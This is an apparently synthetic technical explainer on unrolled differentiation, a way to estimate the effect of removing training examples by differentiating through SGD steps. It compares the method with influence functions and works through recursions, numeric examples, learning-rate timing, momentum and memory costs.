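# Unrolled differentiation: estimating the effect of removing training data by differentiating through training

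## What is being estimated, and what it is compared with

Unrolled differentiation is a method for estimating how a trained machine-learning model would differ if one training example, or a group of them, had been missing from its data. It belongs to training data attribution, the study of how a model's behaviour depends on its training data. Developers use attribution to find mislabelled or harmful examples and to decide which data to keep. Researchers who study the insides of models use it because they can know how a network computes something without knowing where the behaviour came from. For example, *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) examines how 200 fine-tuning examples affected when a small Llama language model refuses a request. The quantity they want is usually called the leave-one-out effect, which is the change in the model, or in one of its outputs, from removing a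 single training example.

### Training as a sequence of small steps

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which form a vector θ. The loss ℓ_i(θ) measures how badly the network does on training example i. The gradient ∇ℓ_i(θ) is the vector of the loss's partial derivatives, one per parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers the loss.

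Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) repeats such steps many times. At step t the algorithm takes a batch of B examples, averages their gradients and moves the parameters against the average. The learning rate η_t sets how far:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − (η_t / B) Σ_{i in batch t} ∇ℓ_i(θ_t)

Training ends after T steps with the parameters θ_T. The initial parameters θ_0 and the order of the batches are normally random. Most runs make several passes through the data, called epochs, so one example usually enters several updates.

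The Hessian H_t, the matrix of second derivatives of the batch loss at step t, describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. If θ moves by a small vector v, the gradient changes by about H_t v. With a single parameter, the Hessian is the ordinary second derivative, which is large where the loss curves sharply and close to zero where the loss is flat. With a million parameters, it has a trillion entries, which makes it impractical to store. The methods here need only the Hessian-vector product H_t v. The program computes it by taking the dot product of the gradient with v, which is a single number, and differentiating that number with respect to θ. This takes about as much computation as a few gradients and doesn't require storing the matrix.

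### Two ways of training without the example

"The model without example k" can mean the result of two quite different experiments.

A replayed run trains again from the same initial parameters, with the same batches in the same order, and leaves out only example k's gradient. *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (Hara, Nitanda and Maehara, 2019) introduced this comparison as "counterfactual SGD". Apart from small numerical noise in the hardware, any difference in the final parameters comes from the missing example. Fresh retraining instead uses a new random initialisation and a new batch order to train on the remaining N − 1 examples.

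*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) describes the difference as one between a specific model and a learning algorithm. Finding out what example k did to an existing model needs the replayed run. Fresh retraining is better for deciding whether to keep the example for the next model. With fresh retraining, the leave-one-out effect has to be a difference between averages over many runs, because two fresh runs give different models even on identical data.

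An estimate can be accurate for one of these comparisons and poor for the other, so a low score is hard to interpret unless you know which comparison the testers made. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of disagreement specification mismatch and distinguishes it from approximation error, the failure to compute a fixed quantity accurately.

The replayed run also has variants. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, remove the example from only one update. This matches Hara and colleagues' definition when training lasts a single epoch, but is a smaller intervention when it lasts several. Below, removal always means removal from every update in which the example appears.

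A third comparison starts from the finished model. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, checked some of their predictions by removing an example and training a small image network for another 30,000 steps from its final parameters. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, pointed out that a model that had not finished learning will change under further training even if no example is removed. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, correct for this by continuing training twice, with and without the example, and taking the difference. This is a sensible test for someone who has only the final model, but it measures how sensitive that model is to the example and cannot recover what the example contributed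 earlier in training.

Every version of direct measurement takes a lot of computation. Measuring the leave-one-out effect of each of N examples requires N additional training runs, and fresh retraining multiplies that by the number of repeats in each average. Hara and colleagues considered the amount of computation high even for N of about 100. When Koh and Liang compared predictions with actual retraining for a simple classifier of handwritten digits, they retrained for 500 of its 55,000 examples. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note in *Under the Influence* that one run per example is infeasible at the scale of large language models. Researchers are therefore interested in estimates that need no retraining.

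### The removal weight and the response

An example is either in the training data or out of it, and one cannot differentiate with respect to a yes-or-no choice. The way round this is to make the choice continuous. Let a number ε, the removal weight, scale down example k's gradient in every update:

θ_{t+1}(ε) = θ_t(ε) − (η_t / B) Σ_{i in batch t} w_i ∇ℓ_i(θ_t(ε)), where w_k = 1 − ε and every other w_i = 1

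Setting ε = 0 gives the original run, ε = 1 gives the replayed run, and ε = 0.5 gives a run in which the example has half its original weight.

The divisor stays at B even after the example is removed, as in Hara and colleagues' setup. Removal therefore deletes one term from the sum and gives the other B − 1 examples no extra weight. If the batch contains only the removed example, the parameters in the replayed run don't change at that step. Fresh retraining would put another example in the empty place, so the two comparisons differ slightly in this respect as well as in their randomness.

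The response r_t is the derivative of θ_t(ε) with respect to ε, taken at ε = 0. It is a vector with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which that parameter would move as example k begins to fade from training. It starts at zero, since the initial parameters do not depend on the data, and each later value follows from the one before. Unrolled differentiation means obtaining r_T by differentiating through the actual sequence of updates, laid out ("unrolled") as one long calculation from θ_0 to θ_T. The first-order prediction for the replayed run is then

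θ_T(1) ≈ θ_T + r_T

The estimate extends the slope at ε = 0 in a straight line to ε = 1. If the true path bends between those points, the prediction differs from the true value by an amount called the first-order error.

Hardly anyone wants the parameters for their own sake. The object of interest is usually a measurement m(θ), a single number computed from the model, such as its loss on one test example. By the chain rule,

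m(θ_T(1)) − m(θ_T) ≈ ∇m(θ_T) · r_T

Suppose the test loss is 0.80 and ∇m · r_T is 0.03. The predicted loss without example k is then 0.83, so the example helped on this test case. A negative value would mean it hurt. The formula uses two straight-line approximations, one for the change in the parameters and one for the resulting change in m. Evaluating m directly at θ_T + r_T avoids the second, but requires running the model once more for each removed example.

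The same definitions cover a group. If ε scales down the gradients of all its members together, the group's response is exactly the sum of the members' responses, because the response is a derivative. The true effect of removing the group may differ from the sum of the true effects of removing each member alone.

Formulas in this literature differ in sign and by factors of N. Koh and Liang add weight to the example, so their derivative has the opposite sign from the one here, and removal is at ε = −1/N. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, multiply the example's gradient by 1 + ε, with removal at ε = −1. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, multiply it by 1 − ε, as here, but place removal at ε = 1/N, which, read literally, removes only 1/N of the gradient. An extra or missing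 factor of N makes the predicted size of an effect wrong but doesn't change how examples are ranked, whereas a wrong sign reverses the ranking. The rest of this report uses 1 − ε, with removal at ε = 1.

### The influence function

The influence function is an older way to get a derivative with respect to an example's weight, and it ignores the training steps. It comes from the robust statistics of the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought it into modern machine learning. It measures how the parameters that minimize the training loss change as one example's weight is reduced.

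Write L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ_i(θ) for the average training loss and θ̂ for the parameters that minimise it. At a minimum the gradient is zero. With example k scaled down by ε, the new minimum θ̂(ε) must therefore satisfy

∇L(θ̂(ε)) − (ε/N) ∇ℓ_k(θ̂(ε)) = 0

Differentiating this equation with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives H · dθ̂/dε − (1/N) ∇ℓ_k(θ̂) = 0, where H is the Hessian of L at θ̂. Solving for the derivative yields the influence-function formula:

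dθ̂/dε = (1/N) H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_k(θ̂)

The predicted effect of removing example k on a measurement m is (1/N) ∇m(θ̂) · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_k(θ̂). At the minimum, the gradients of the examples' losses sum to zero. When one example is removed, the parameters shift until the remaining gradients sum to zero again. Multiplying by H⁻¹ makes this shift smaller in directions where the loss curves steeply and larger in directions where it is nearly flat.

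The derivation makes the classical assumptions that the loss has a unique optimum and that training has reached it. Strict convexity, meaning that the loss curves upwards in every direction, guarantees that the optimum is unique. The Hessian must also be positive definite, so that it can be inverted. Under these conditions, a replayed run and fresh retraining finish at the same point wherever they start, provided both train to the end. That may be why the older literature had little reason to separate them. For the digit classifier mentioned above, a logistic regression that satisfies the assumptions, Koh and Liang found that predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely.

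Neural networks generally satisfy neither condition. Their losses have directions of negative curvature and flat directions, which leave H without an inverse, and developers rarely train them to an optimum. People still evaluate the formula at θ_T, and they add a small multiple of the identity matrix to H, known as damping, so that the inverse exists. Bae and colleagues showed in 2022 that damping also changes what the formula estimates, since it amounts to adding a penalty on the distance between the new parameters and the old ones.

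### A run that stops early

The second assumption fails in a way that simple arithmetic can show. Developers often stop training when the error on held-out data is lowest, well before the training loss reaches its minimum. Take a single parameter, an average loss with constant curvature σ, and ordinary gradient descent that uses all N examples at every step with learning rate η. Let example k's gradient be a constant g. This makes the effect of removal exactly proportional to ε, so there is no first-order error and only the stopping matters. At each step the gap between the runs with and without the example shrinks by the factor 1 − ησ and then grows by ηg/N. After T steps it is

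(g/N) × [1 − (1 − ησ)^T] / σ

The influence function gives (g/N) × 1/σ, the limit of this expression as T grows. With η = 0.1 and 100 training steps, the actual gap for curvature σ = 1 is 1.00 in units of g/N, which matches the influence function. For σ = 0.001, the actual gap is 9.95, but the influence function gives 1,000, about a hundred times too much. Another 9,900 steps would bring the gap only to 632. In this nearly flat direction, the run stopped long before reaching the new minimum, so the minimum's position is a poor guide to where the run ended. The 2024 paper by Bae and colleagues illustrates the same effect with two parameters, one along a steep direction and one along a shallow one.

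Differentiating through training gives the right answer here because it computes how the parameters at step T respond, wherever they are. The method requires the loss to be twice differentiable along the training path, but it doesn't require a unique optimum or convergence.

The length of training can matter even where the classical assumptions hold. Li and colleagues trained a logistic regression on small pictures of clothing, a convex model whose single optimum they could find accurately. From that optimum, they ranked training examples by their effect after one gradient step, after five unrolled steps and after complete re-optimisation (the influence function). The five-step ranking stayed close to the one-step ranking, but the influence-function ranking was almost uncorrelated with it. Flat directions and multiple optima cannot explain this gap, because the model has neither. The rankings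 differ because they measure effects after different amounts of training. The experiment is small and does not follow a real training run from its beginning, but it isolates the effect of training length.

The influence function also does not account for the learning-rate schedule or for when an example appeared. This is a serious limitation when a model trains on one dataset and then another, as when a developer fine-tunes a pretrained language model. By the end, the model may have partly forgotten the first dataset. Applied to both datasets together, the influence function assumes that the final parameters are optimal for the combined data, and it cannot treat removal from the first stage separately. The response can handle this case because an example from the first stage affects θ_T only through the updates that came after it.

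## How a removed example's effect passes from one training step to the next

Leaving out an example changes the parameters directly at every step whose batch contained it. Later steps start from slightly different parameters and compute slightly different gradients, so the original change shrinks, grows or changes direction. The response r_t includes both effects, and its recurrence comes from differentiating a single SGD update.

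### Differentiating one update

Let δ_t be 1 if batch t contains example k and 0 if it doesn't. With removal weight ε, the update is the ordinary one with a fraction ε of example k's gradient put back:

θ_{t+1}(ε) = θ_t(ε) − (η_t / B) Σ_{i in batch t} ∇ℓ_i(θ_t(ε)) + ε (η_t / B) δ_t ∇ℓ_k(θ_t(ε))

Now differentiate each term with respect to ε and set ε = 0.

- The derivative of θ_t(ε) is r_t, by definition.
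- In the sum over the batch, ε acts only through the parameters. By the chain rule, each gradient changes at the rate ∇²ℓ_i(θ_t) r_t. The average of these second-derivative matrices over the batch is the Hessian H_t, so the whole term contributes −η_t H_t r_t.
- The last term is a product of ε and something that depends on ε. The product rule gives (η_t / B) δ_t ∇ℓ_k(θ_t), plus a piece that still carries a factor of ε and so vanishes at ε = 0.

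Writing g_t for ∇ℓ_k(θ_t), the removed example's gradient at step t, and adding up:

r_{t+1} = (I − η_t H_t) r_t + (η_t / B) δ_t g_t, starting from r_0 = 0

Mlodozeniec and colleagues state the same recursion.

The term (η_t / B) δ_t g_t is the new effect that removing example k adds at step t. When the batch contains the example, an ordinary update subtracts (η_t / B) g_t for it. A run without the example skips that subtraction, so the term has a positive sign. If the batch doesn't contain the example, the term is zero. Bae and colleagues draw their batches with replacement, so a batch can contain the same example more than once, and their δ_t counts the copies.

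The step matrix I − η_t H_t describes how an update changes an existing displacement. Suppose two runs process the same batch, one from θ_t and the other from θ_t + v, with v small. Their gradients differ by about H_t v, so after the update the runs are about v − η_t H_t v apart. Along a direction in which the loss has curvature h (an eigenvector of H_t with eigenvalue h), the update multiplies the gap by 1 − η_t h. With a learning rate of 0.1, a curvature of 1 shrinks the gap to 0.9 of its size, a curvature of 0 leaves it unchanged, and a curvature of −1 stretches it to 1.1. Very sharp positive curvature also makes the gap grow. At h = 25 the factor is −1.5, so the gap changes sign and becomes 1.5 times as large.

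H_t is the Hessian of the loss on the full batch, including example k, because we take the derivative with respect to the example's weight at the point where it still has its full weight.

### The sum over all uses of the example

Applying the recursion three times gives

r_1 = (η_0 / B) δ_0 g_0

r_2 = (I − η_1 H_1) (η_0 / B) δ_0 g_0 + (η_1 / B) δ_1 g_1

r_3 = (I − η_2 H_2)(I − η_1 H_1) (η_0 / B) δ_0 g_0 + (I − η_2 H_2) (η_1 / B) δ_1 g_1 + (η_2 / B) δ_2 g_2

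Each gradient enters once and then picks up the step matrix of every later step. The matrix of its own step never multiplies it, since the displacement doesn't exist until that step is over. For a run of T steps,

r_T = Σ_{t=0}^{T−1} (η_t / B) δ_t (I − η_{T−1} H_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − η_{t+1} H_{t+1}) g_t

where the term for the last step, t = T − 1, has no matrices in it. To confirm the formula for any T, multiply it by I − η_T H_T and add (η_T / B) δ_T g_T: the result is the same formula for T + 1 steps. The order of the matrices matters, with the latest step on the left, because Hessians from different steps don't generally commute.

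Hara and colleagues first derived this expression for a single epoch, then added one such term for each further use of the example. Bae and colleagues reach the same product, starting one step after the example's use, but with the opposite sign because of their convention for ε. The version in an appendix by Mlodozeniec and colleagues differs from all of these and from their own recursion, because it has a minus sign in front and its product starts and ends one step too early. With two steps, for example, their formula multiplies g_0 by I − η_0 H_0, while the recursion gives I − η_1 H_1. This error should not have affected their experiments, since they computed the response by carrying it forward during training and not from the printed sum.

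Each term of the sum is the predicted effect of removing the example from one update only. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) studies this quantity, as do Deng and colleagues. These single-step predictions add up exactly to the prediction for removing the example from all steps, because they are terms of one derivative. The true effects need not add up in this way, as even a very small model can show.

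### Four data points and three steps

Suppose a model has one parameter θ, and its loss on a data point x is ½(θ − x)². The data are 0, 0, 0 and 4. Every batch contains all four points, the learning rate is 0.5, and training runs for three steps from θ_0 = 0. The question is what would have happened without the point x = 4.

The gradient for a point x is θ − x, so the average gradient is θ − 1 and each update moves θ halfway towards 1. The curvature is 1 everywhere, so the step matrix is 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The factor η/B is 0.5/4 = 0.125. The recursion is therefore r_{t+1} = 0.5 r_t + 0.125 g_t, where g_t = θ_t − 4.

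| Step t | Parameter θ_t | Gradient g_t of x = 4 | Response r_t | Replayed run without x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −3.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | −3.25 | −0.6875 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.875 | not needed | −0.75 | 0 |

For example, r_2 = 0.5 × (−0.5) + 0.125 × (−3.5) = −0.25 − 0.4375 = −0.6875. The replayed run without x = 4 stays at 0, because it starts there and its three remaining points are all at 0. The true change in the final parameter is therefore −0.875, while the response predicts −0.75, which would put the end of that run at 0.125.

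The derivative misses this last part because it holds the curvature fixed, although removing a point changes it. Each of the four points contributes a quarter of the curvature, so removing x = 4 while still dividing by 4 lowers it from 1 to 0.75. An update then multiplies an existing gap by 0.625, but the derivative still uses 0.5 and so shrinks the gap too fast. Replacing 0.5 with 0.625 in the recursion gives −0.5, −0.75 and −0.875, which are exactly the true gaps.

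The same error can be seen in the closed form. Its three terms, −0.125, −0.21875 and −0.40625, are the exact effects of removing x = 4 from the update at step 0, 1 or 2 alone. Removing it from all three has a larger effect than their sum because the removals interact. The first removal keeps θ at 0, so the point's gradient at the next step would have been −4 instead of the −3.5 in the original run, and leaving it out again therefore has a larger effect. For losses that are quadratic in the parameters, as here, this interaction is the only source of first-order error. In a neural network, the other examples' curvature also changes as the parameters move, so the estimate has some error even for removal from a single update. Deng and colleagues found that this single-update error grows with the learning rate and the number of remaining steps.

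The straight line's error grows with the weight ε. At ε = 0.1, the actual final parameter is 0.799 and the straight line gives 0.8. At ε = 0.5 the values are 0.470 and 0.5, and at ε = 1 they are 0 and 0.125. Doubling ε from 0.5 to 1 roughly quadruples the error, as expected when the main neglected term is proportional to ε².

The size of the error also depends on which example is removed. Removing one of the zeros would raise the final parameter by 0.133, and the response predicts 0.125, an error of about 6 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for x = 4. The predicted change for removing all the data is exactly the sum of the four responses, −0.375. This is less than half the true change, which is again −0.875 because the parameter would never move from its starting value.

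Longer training would not cure this. The original run converges to 1 and the replayed run stays at 0, so the true change tends to −1, but the response tends to −0.75. This is also the value from the influence function, which has the same first-order error. (That r_3 already equals −0.75 is a coincidence of the numbers.)

### The formula for fixed curvature

In the four-point example, the gradient g_t shrinks as the model learns. Holding it fixed at g gives the setting of the earlier run that stopped early: full batches of N examples, a constant learning rate η and, in the direction considered, a constant curvature h. The unrolled recursion is then a geometric series:

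r_T = (ηg / N) [1 + (1 − ηh) + (1 − ηh)² + … + (1 − ηh)^{T−1}]

Its sum is the formula behind that comparison:

r_T = (1 − (1 − ηh)^T) g / (hN)

The factor 1 − (1 − ηh)^T is the share of the eventual change, g/(hN), that has occurred after T steps. The table compares the multipliers of g/N for more curvatures, again with η = 0.1 and T = 100. The last column is for a damped influence function, which replaces 1/h with 1/(h + λ), with λ = 0.1.

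| Curvature h | Response after 100 steps | Influence function, 1/h | Damped, 1/(h + 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 6.34 | 10 | 5.00 |
| 0.01 | 9.52 | 100 | 9.09 |
| 0.001 | 9.95 | 1,000 | 9.90 |
| −0.01 | 10.5 | −100 | 11.1 |

As the direction gets flatter, the response levels off near 10, because with zero curvature a hundred steps of size 0.1 move the parameter a total of ηT = 10 per unit of gradient. The influence function's estimate instead grows without bound. When the curvature is negative, the estimate has the wrong sign, because it is the displacement to a stationary point that training is moving away from.

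The damping value of 0.1 is 1/(ηT) for this run. Bae and colleagues noticed that with λ = 1/(ηT), the curve 1/(h + λ) has nearly the same shape as the response. In this interpretation, damping, which people usually have to tune by hand, accounts for the length of training, so a short run needs more damping than a long one. The match is rough in the middle of the range, where the damped value is about a fifth too low, but damping removes nearly all of the hundredfold error at the flat end.

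The influence function applies only once the gap has come close to its final size, which takes roughly 1/(ηh) steps, or 10 steps for h = 1 and 10,000 for h = 0.001. Which of two examples matters more can therefore depend on when training stops. Suppose example A has a gradient of 20 along the steep direction (h = 1), example B has a gradient of 1 along the flat one (h = 0.001), and the measurement is equally sensitive to both directions. After 100 steps, A's effect is 20 (in units of 1/N) and B's is 9.95. After 1,000 steps, A's effect is still 20, but B's is about 95. The influence function estimates B's effect as fifty times A's, however long the run.

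Real networks have different curvatures in many directions, and both the curvatures and the directions change during training. The formula then no longer holds exactly, and the calculation requires the full product of step matrices, but steep and flat directions still have competing effects.

### Learning rates and the timing of an example

If the learning rate varies while the gradient and curvature stay fixed, the same argument gives

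r_T = [1 − (1 − η_0 h)(1 − η_1 h) ⋯ (1 − η_{T−1} h)] g / (hN)

For an example present in every batch, the schedule matters mainly through the sum of the learning rates. Lowering the rate linearly from 0.1 to 0.001 over the hundred steps halves that sum. This cuts the multiplier in the flat direction from 9.95 to about 5.04, but barely changes it in the steep direction, where the smaller sum is still enough to complete the adjustment.

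Timing matters more when an example appears only once, as most documents do in the pretraining of a language model. The closed form then has a single term. In a direction of curvature h, an example that enters at step t ends up with the multiplier

η_t (1 − η_{t+1} h)(1 − η_{t+2} h) ⋯ (1 − η_{T−1} h)

on g/B. A high learning rate at step t makes the direct effect larger. The later steps then wear it down, and they do so faster if their own learning rates are high. Here are the multipliers for an example that enters at one of five points in the same hundred-step run, assuming that its gradient would be the same at each.

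| Step that uses the example | h = 1, constant rate | h = 1, falling rate | h = 0.001, constant rate | h = 0.001, falling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000003 | 0.0006 | 0.0990 | 0.0995 |
| 50 | 0.0006 | 0.0144 | 0.0995 | 0.0499 |
| 68 | 0.0038 | 0.0194 | 0.0997 | 0.0320 |
| 90 | 0.0387 | 0.0096 | 0.0999 | 0.0100 |
| 99 | 0.1000 | 0.0010 | 0.1000 | 0.0010 |

With a constant learning rate, the last example always has the largest effect. The gap is widest in the steep direction, where later training almost erases the effect of the example at step 0. With a falling rate, an example in the steep direction has the largest effect at step 68, because later examples get steps that are too small and earlier ones have too much training after them. In the flat direction, later training removes almost none of an example's effect, so the multiplier follows the learning rate and the first example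 has the largest effect. In general, moving an example from step t to step t+1 increases its effect as long as 1/η_{t+1} − 1/η_t is less than the curvature h, which means the learning rate isn't falling too fast relative to the curvature.

Experiments on language models show the same reversal between schedules. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) took a 630-million-parameter model, already trained on 200 billion tokens of web text, and trained it on another 21 billion tokens. A fixed share of these was mathematical text, and the experimenters varied when they introduced it. When the learning rate fell throughout this phase, introducing the mathematics earlier, mixed with web text, gave a lower final loss on mathematics than saving it all for the end. When they held the learning rate constant and changed nothing else, saving it for the end gave the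 lowest loss among schedules that switched to a fixed mixture. The reversal also appeared in a model of about three billion parameters with a different architecture. The best results came from keeping the learning rate high after introducing the mathematics and lowering it only over the last 10 to 40 per cent of the training that included it.

To explain the reversal, the study analyses SGD on a quadratic loss, a model similar to the fixed-curvature formula but with gradient noise. In that model, putting all the special data at the end is optimal under a constant learning rate but may not be if the rate falls steeply enough. The study is good evidence that the trade-off exists at a useful scale. It is weaker evidence about the response, because the experiments rearranged billions of tokens and measured the loss on a whole kind of text. They did not remove an example and compare the result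 with a derivative.

Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, looked more closely at the position of individual batches. They measured the loss of fully trained language models on each batch of the training data, in the order in which training had used them. The resulting curve had a valley, so the models had retained some batches better than others. The valley's position depended on the learning-rate schedule. In one set of runs, the learning rate dropped to a hundredth of its peak after 70 per cent of training, and the valley came before the drop. The researchers then trained ten models of 610 million parameters, each with the same code-rich text in a different tenth of the run. The model that received this text in the valley had the lowest loss on held-out text of the same kind.

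The multiplier for a single use predicts a valley in about that place. An example used just before the drop has a large direct effect, which the tiny steps that follow barely reduce. After the drop, an example's direct effect is a hundred times smaller.

Bergsma and colleagues predict the curve from a formula with the same structure. Their optimiser, AdamW, includes weight decay, which multiplies all parameters by 1 − η_t λ at each step, where λ is a small constant. The update made at step i therefore reaches the final parameters with a weight proportional to η_i (1 − η_{i+1} λ) ⋯ (1 − η_T λ), in which λ takes the place of the curvature h and is the same in every direction. This weight alone overstated the importance of early batches. To fit the measured curves, the researchers multiplied a power of it by a power of the fraction of training completed. They attribute the need for this correction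 to shifts in each batch's loss surface after the model has moved on. There may be a further reason. Their weights treat later updates as fixed, but changing the parameters at step i also changes every later gradient, an effect the step matrix includes through H_t. Where the loss curves upwards, the changed gradients counteract the original change, so early effects fade faster than they would from weight decay alone.

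## Computing the response during training, and what it costs

The recursion for r_{t+1} depends only on r_t, the current parameters and the current batch. A training program has all of these in memory when it takes step t, so it can update the response as it trains and overwrite the old value. The closed-form sum gives the same r_T, but evaluating it after training requires the parameters from every step since the example's first use.

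### The algorithm

For plain SGD and any number of tracked examples, the calculation is:

```
θ ← initial parameters
r_k ← 0 for each tracked example k

for t = 0, 1, …, T − 1:
    G ← average gradient of batch t at θ
    for each tracked example k:
        q ← H_t r_k          (Hessian-vector product for batch t at θ)
        if batch t contains k:
            r_k ← r_k − η_t q + (η_t / B) ∇ℓ_k(θ)
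        else:
            r_k ← r_k − η_t q
    θ ← θ − η_t G

return θ and every r_k
```

At each step, the program has to update every r_k before it updates θ, because the Hessian and the example's gradient are both evaluated at the old parameters θ_t. To track a group with a single vector, it sums the gradients of all the group's members in the batch.

This is forward-mode automatic differentiation, which carries derivatives along with a computation from its inputs to its outputs. Researchers had already used it on training runs to tune settings such as the learning rate. Mlodozeniec and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, they are the first to use such techniques to compute the response efficiently. However, *HYDRA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) had already given the same forward recursion for the weight of a training example, with the same time and memory requirements, although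 its faster main method drops the Hessian. *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also used the recursion, to remove people's data from trained models on request.

### Applying the step matrix without forming it

The Jacobian of a function with many inputs and outputs is the matrix of all its partial derivatives. A Jacobian-vector product multiplies that matrix by a vector, which gives the rate at which each output changes as the inputs move along that vector.

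Forward mode computes this product by tracking each number in the program along with its rate of change. Each operation updates both. For example, if a and b have rates a′ and b′, multiplying them gives the value ab and the rate a′b + ab′. The program uses only the Jacobian's product with one vector, so it never builds the full matrix.

Forward-mode differentiation can also discard intermediate results as it runs. In a chain of operations, each new value and its rate replace the previous pair, so the computation needs exactly twice the memory of the original function, as *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) shows. Where a computation branches, the program can release a pair once every operation that uses it has finished. However, each pass gives the derivative in only one direction. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that a full gradient with respect to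 n inputs takes n times as much computation as a single directional derivative. For one removed example, the only input of interest is the removal weight ε, so one pass is enough.

Each training step updates the response with a Jacobian-vector product of the whole SGD update, removal weight included, as a function of θ and ε. The product is evaluated at (θ_t, 0) in the direction (r_t, 1), so θ changes at the rate r_t while ε changes at the rate 1. This computation returns the value θ_{t+1} and the rate r_{t+1}, which includes both the step matrix times r_t and the new contribution from the example's gradient.

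The second step of the four-point example shows how each value and its rate are computed together. At the start of that step, θ = 0.5 with rate r = −0.5, and ε = 0 with rate 1. Each of the three points at zero has a gradient of 0.5, with rate −0.5. The weighted gradient of the point at 4 is (1 − ε)(θ − 4), which equals −3.5 and, by the product rule, has rate −0.5 + 3.5 = 3. The four gradients add up to −2 and their rates to 1.5. Multiplying these sums by η/B = 0.125 and subtracting the results from θ and r gives θ = 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 and r = −0.5 − 0.1875 = −0.6875, the values in the earlier table.

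Each update to a neural network uses a gradient that the program computes by backpropagation, the reverse-mode method that works from the loss back to the parameters. Forward mode differentiates this whole procedure along r_t. During each step, the program must store the network's intermediate values and their rates of change, but it can discard them before the next step.

### Momentum needs a second derivative vector

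Many training programs use momentum, which adds a decaying memory of past gradients to each update. Write u_t for this running sum, μ for the fraction of it that survives each step, and G_t(θ_t) for the batch gradient:

u_{t+1} = μ u_t + G_t(θ_t)

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η_t u_{t+1}

Removing an example changes u_t as well as θ_t. Let s_t be the derivative of u_t with respect to ε. The batch gradient changes at the rate H_t r_t because the parameters have moved, and at the rate −(δ_t / B) g_t because the example's own gradient is fading. Differentiating both lines gives

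s_{t+1} = μ s_t + H_t r_t − (δ_t / B) g_t

r_{t+1} = r_t − η_t s_{t+1}

starting from s_0 = r_0 = 0. With μ = 0 the two lines collapse into the recursion for plain SGD. Chen and colleagues give the same pair of equations with the opposite sign on the example's gradient, because their weight strengthens the example. They also include ordinary weight decay with coefficient λ, which adds λ r_t to the first line.

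Leaving out s_t would cause a large error. Suppose training uses an example once, in a flat direction, with μ = 0.9 and a constant learning rate. The step that uses it changes r by (η/B) g. The next step adds 0.9 of that amount, the one after adds 0.81, and so on. After ten steps the response is 6.5 times its first value, and it eventually reaches ten times that value, so a program that carried only r would miss nine tenths of the effect.

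If an optimiser stores quantities between steps that depend on past gradients, each one needs its own derivative. Momentum therefore doubles the memory for each tracked example, and Adam triples it because it keeps two running averages.

### An implementation in PyTorch

Mlodozeniec and colleagues pass the optimiser's update to torch.func.jvp, a PyTorch function that computes Jacobian-vector products, instead of coding these equations by hand. For each example or group they want to remove, they keep one derivative and the corresponding derivative of the optimiser's state.

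The networks in these experiments are small. One predicts the strength of concrete from eight measurements and has three hidden layers of 128 units, or about 34,000 parameters. Its training runs for 580 steps with a batch size of 32 and momentum of 0.9. At 4 bytes per number, the response and the momentum derivative together take about 0.27 MB per group, so hundreds of groups fit easily on one graphics processor. The larger network classifies handwritten digits and has about 567,000 parameters, so it needs about 4.5 MB per group. These experiments show that the exact calculation is practical for small networks, but they don't test the memory problem in large ones.

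### What "linear time and constant space" means

Mlodozeniec and colleagues say that the recursion takes linear time and constant space "with respect to training duration", so doubling the number of training steps doubles the computation and leaves memory use unchanged. Both still grow with model size and with the number of examples or groups that the program tracks separately.

For K tracked examples, each step requires one ordinary gradient and K Hessian-vector products. Mlodozeniec and colleagues estimate that one such product takes roughly as much computation as a forward and backward pass through the network, while Chen and colleagues say it usually takes two additional backpropagations. Either way, these products account for most of the computation. When Chen and colleagues left them out, one of their calculations ran 971 times faster but gave only an approximate result.

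Tracking every example takes much more computation. With a fixed number of epochs, the number of training steps and the number of vectors to update at each step both grow in proportion to the size of the dataset, so a dataset ten times as large takes about a hundred times as much computation. Qiao and colleagues, whose method prepares a vector for every example, list this quadratic growth as a limitation.

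A model with a billion parameters at 4 bytes each takes 4 GB of memory, and so does each response.

| What the program keeps | Memory |
|---|---|
| Response for one example, plain SGD | 4 GB |
| Response for one example, with momentum | 8 GB |
| Responses for 1,000 examples, plain SGD | 4 TB |
| Responses for 1,000 examples, with momentum | 8 TB |
| Parameters from 10,000 training steps | 40 TB |

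The last row is for saving a full checkpoint at every step of a 10,000-step run and computing responses afterwards. The checkpoints take ten times as much space as a thousand responses under plain SGD, but they make it possible to study any example later. At 10,000 tracked examples the two options take equal space, and beyond that the checkpoints take less.

Four terabytes of vectors is also awkward to handle because the program has to update them at every step. If they don't fit in the processors' memory and are kept on disk, a 10,000-step run reads 40,000 TB and writes the same amount. Tracking only 100 examples at a time cuts the memory to 400 GB, but requires ten training runs instead of one.

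It is often better to store one vector for a group of examples than one for each example. To study what a model learned from one publisher, for instance, a single 4 GB vector covers all of that publisher's documents. Qiao and colleagues suggest one vector per user for the same reason. Working backwards from a single chosen measurement doesn't need a vector for each example, but it requires the parameters from earlier training steps.

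### When it is cheaper to train again

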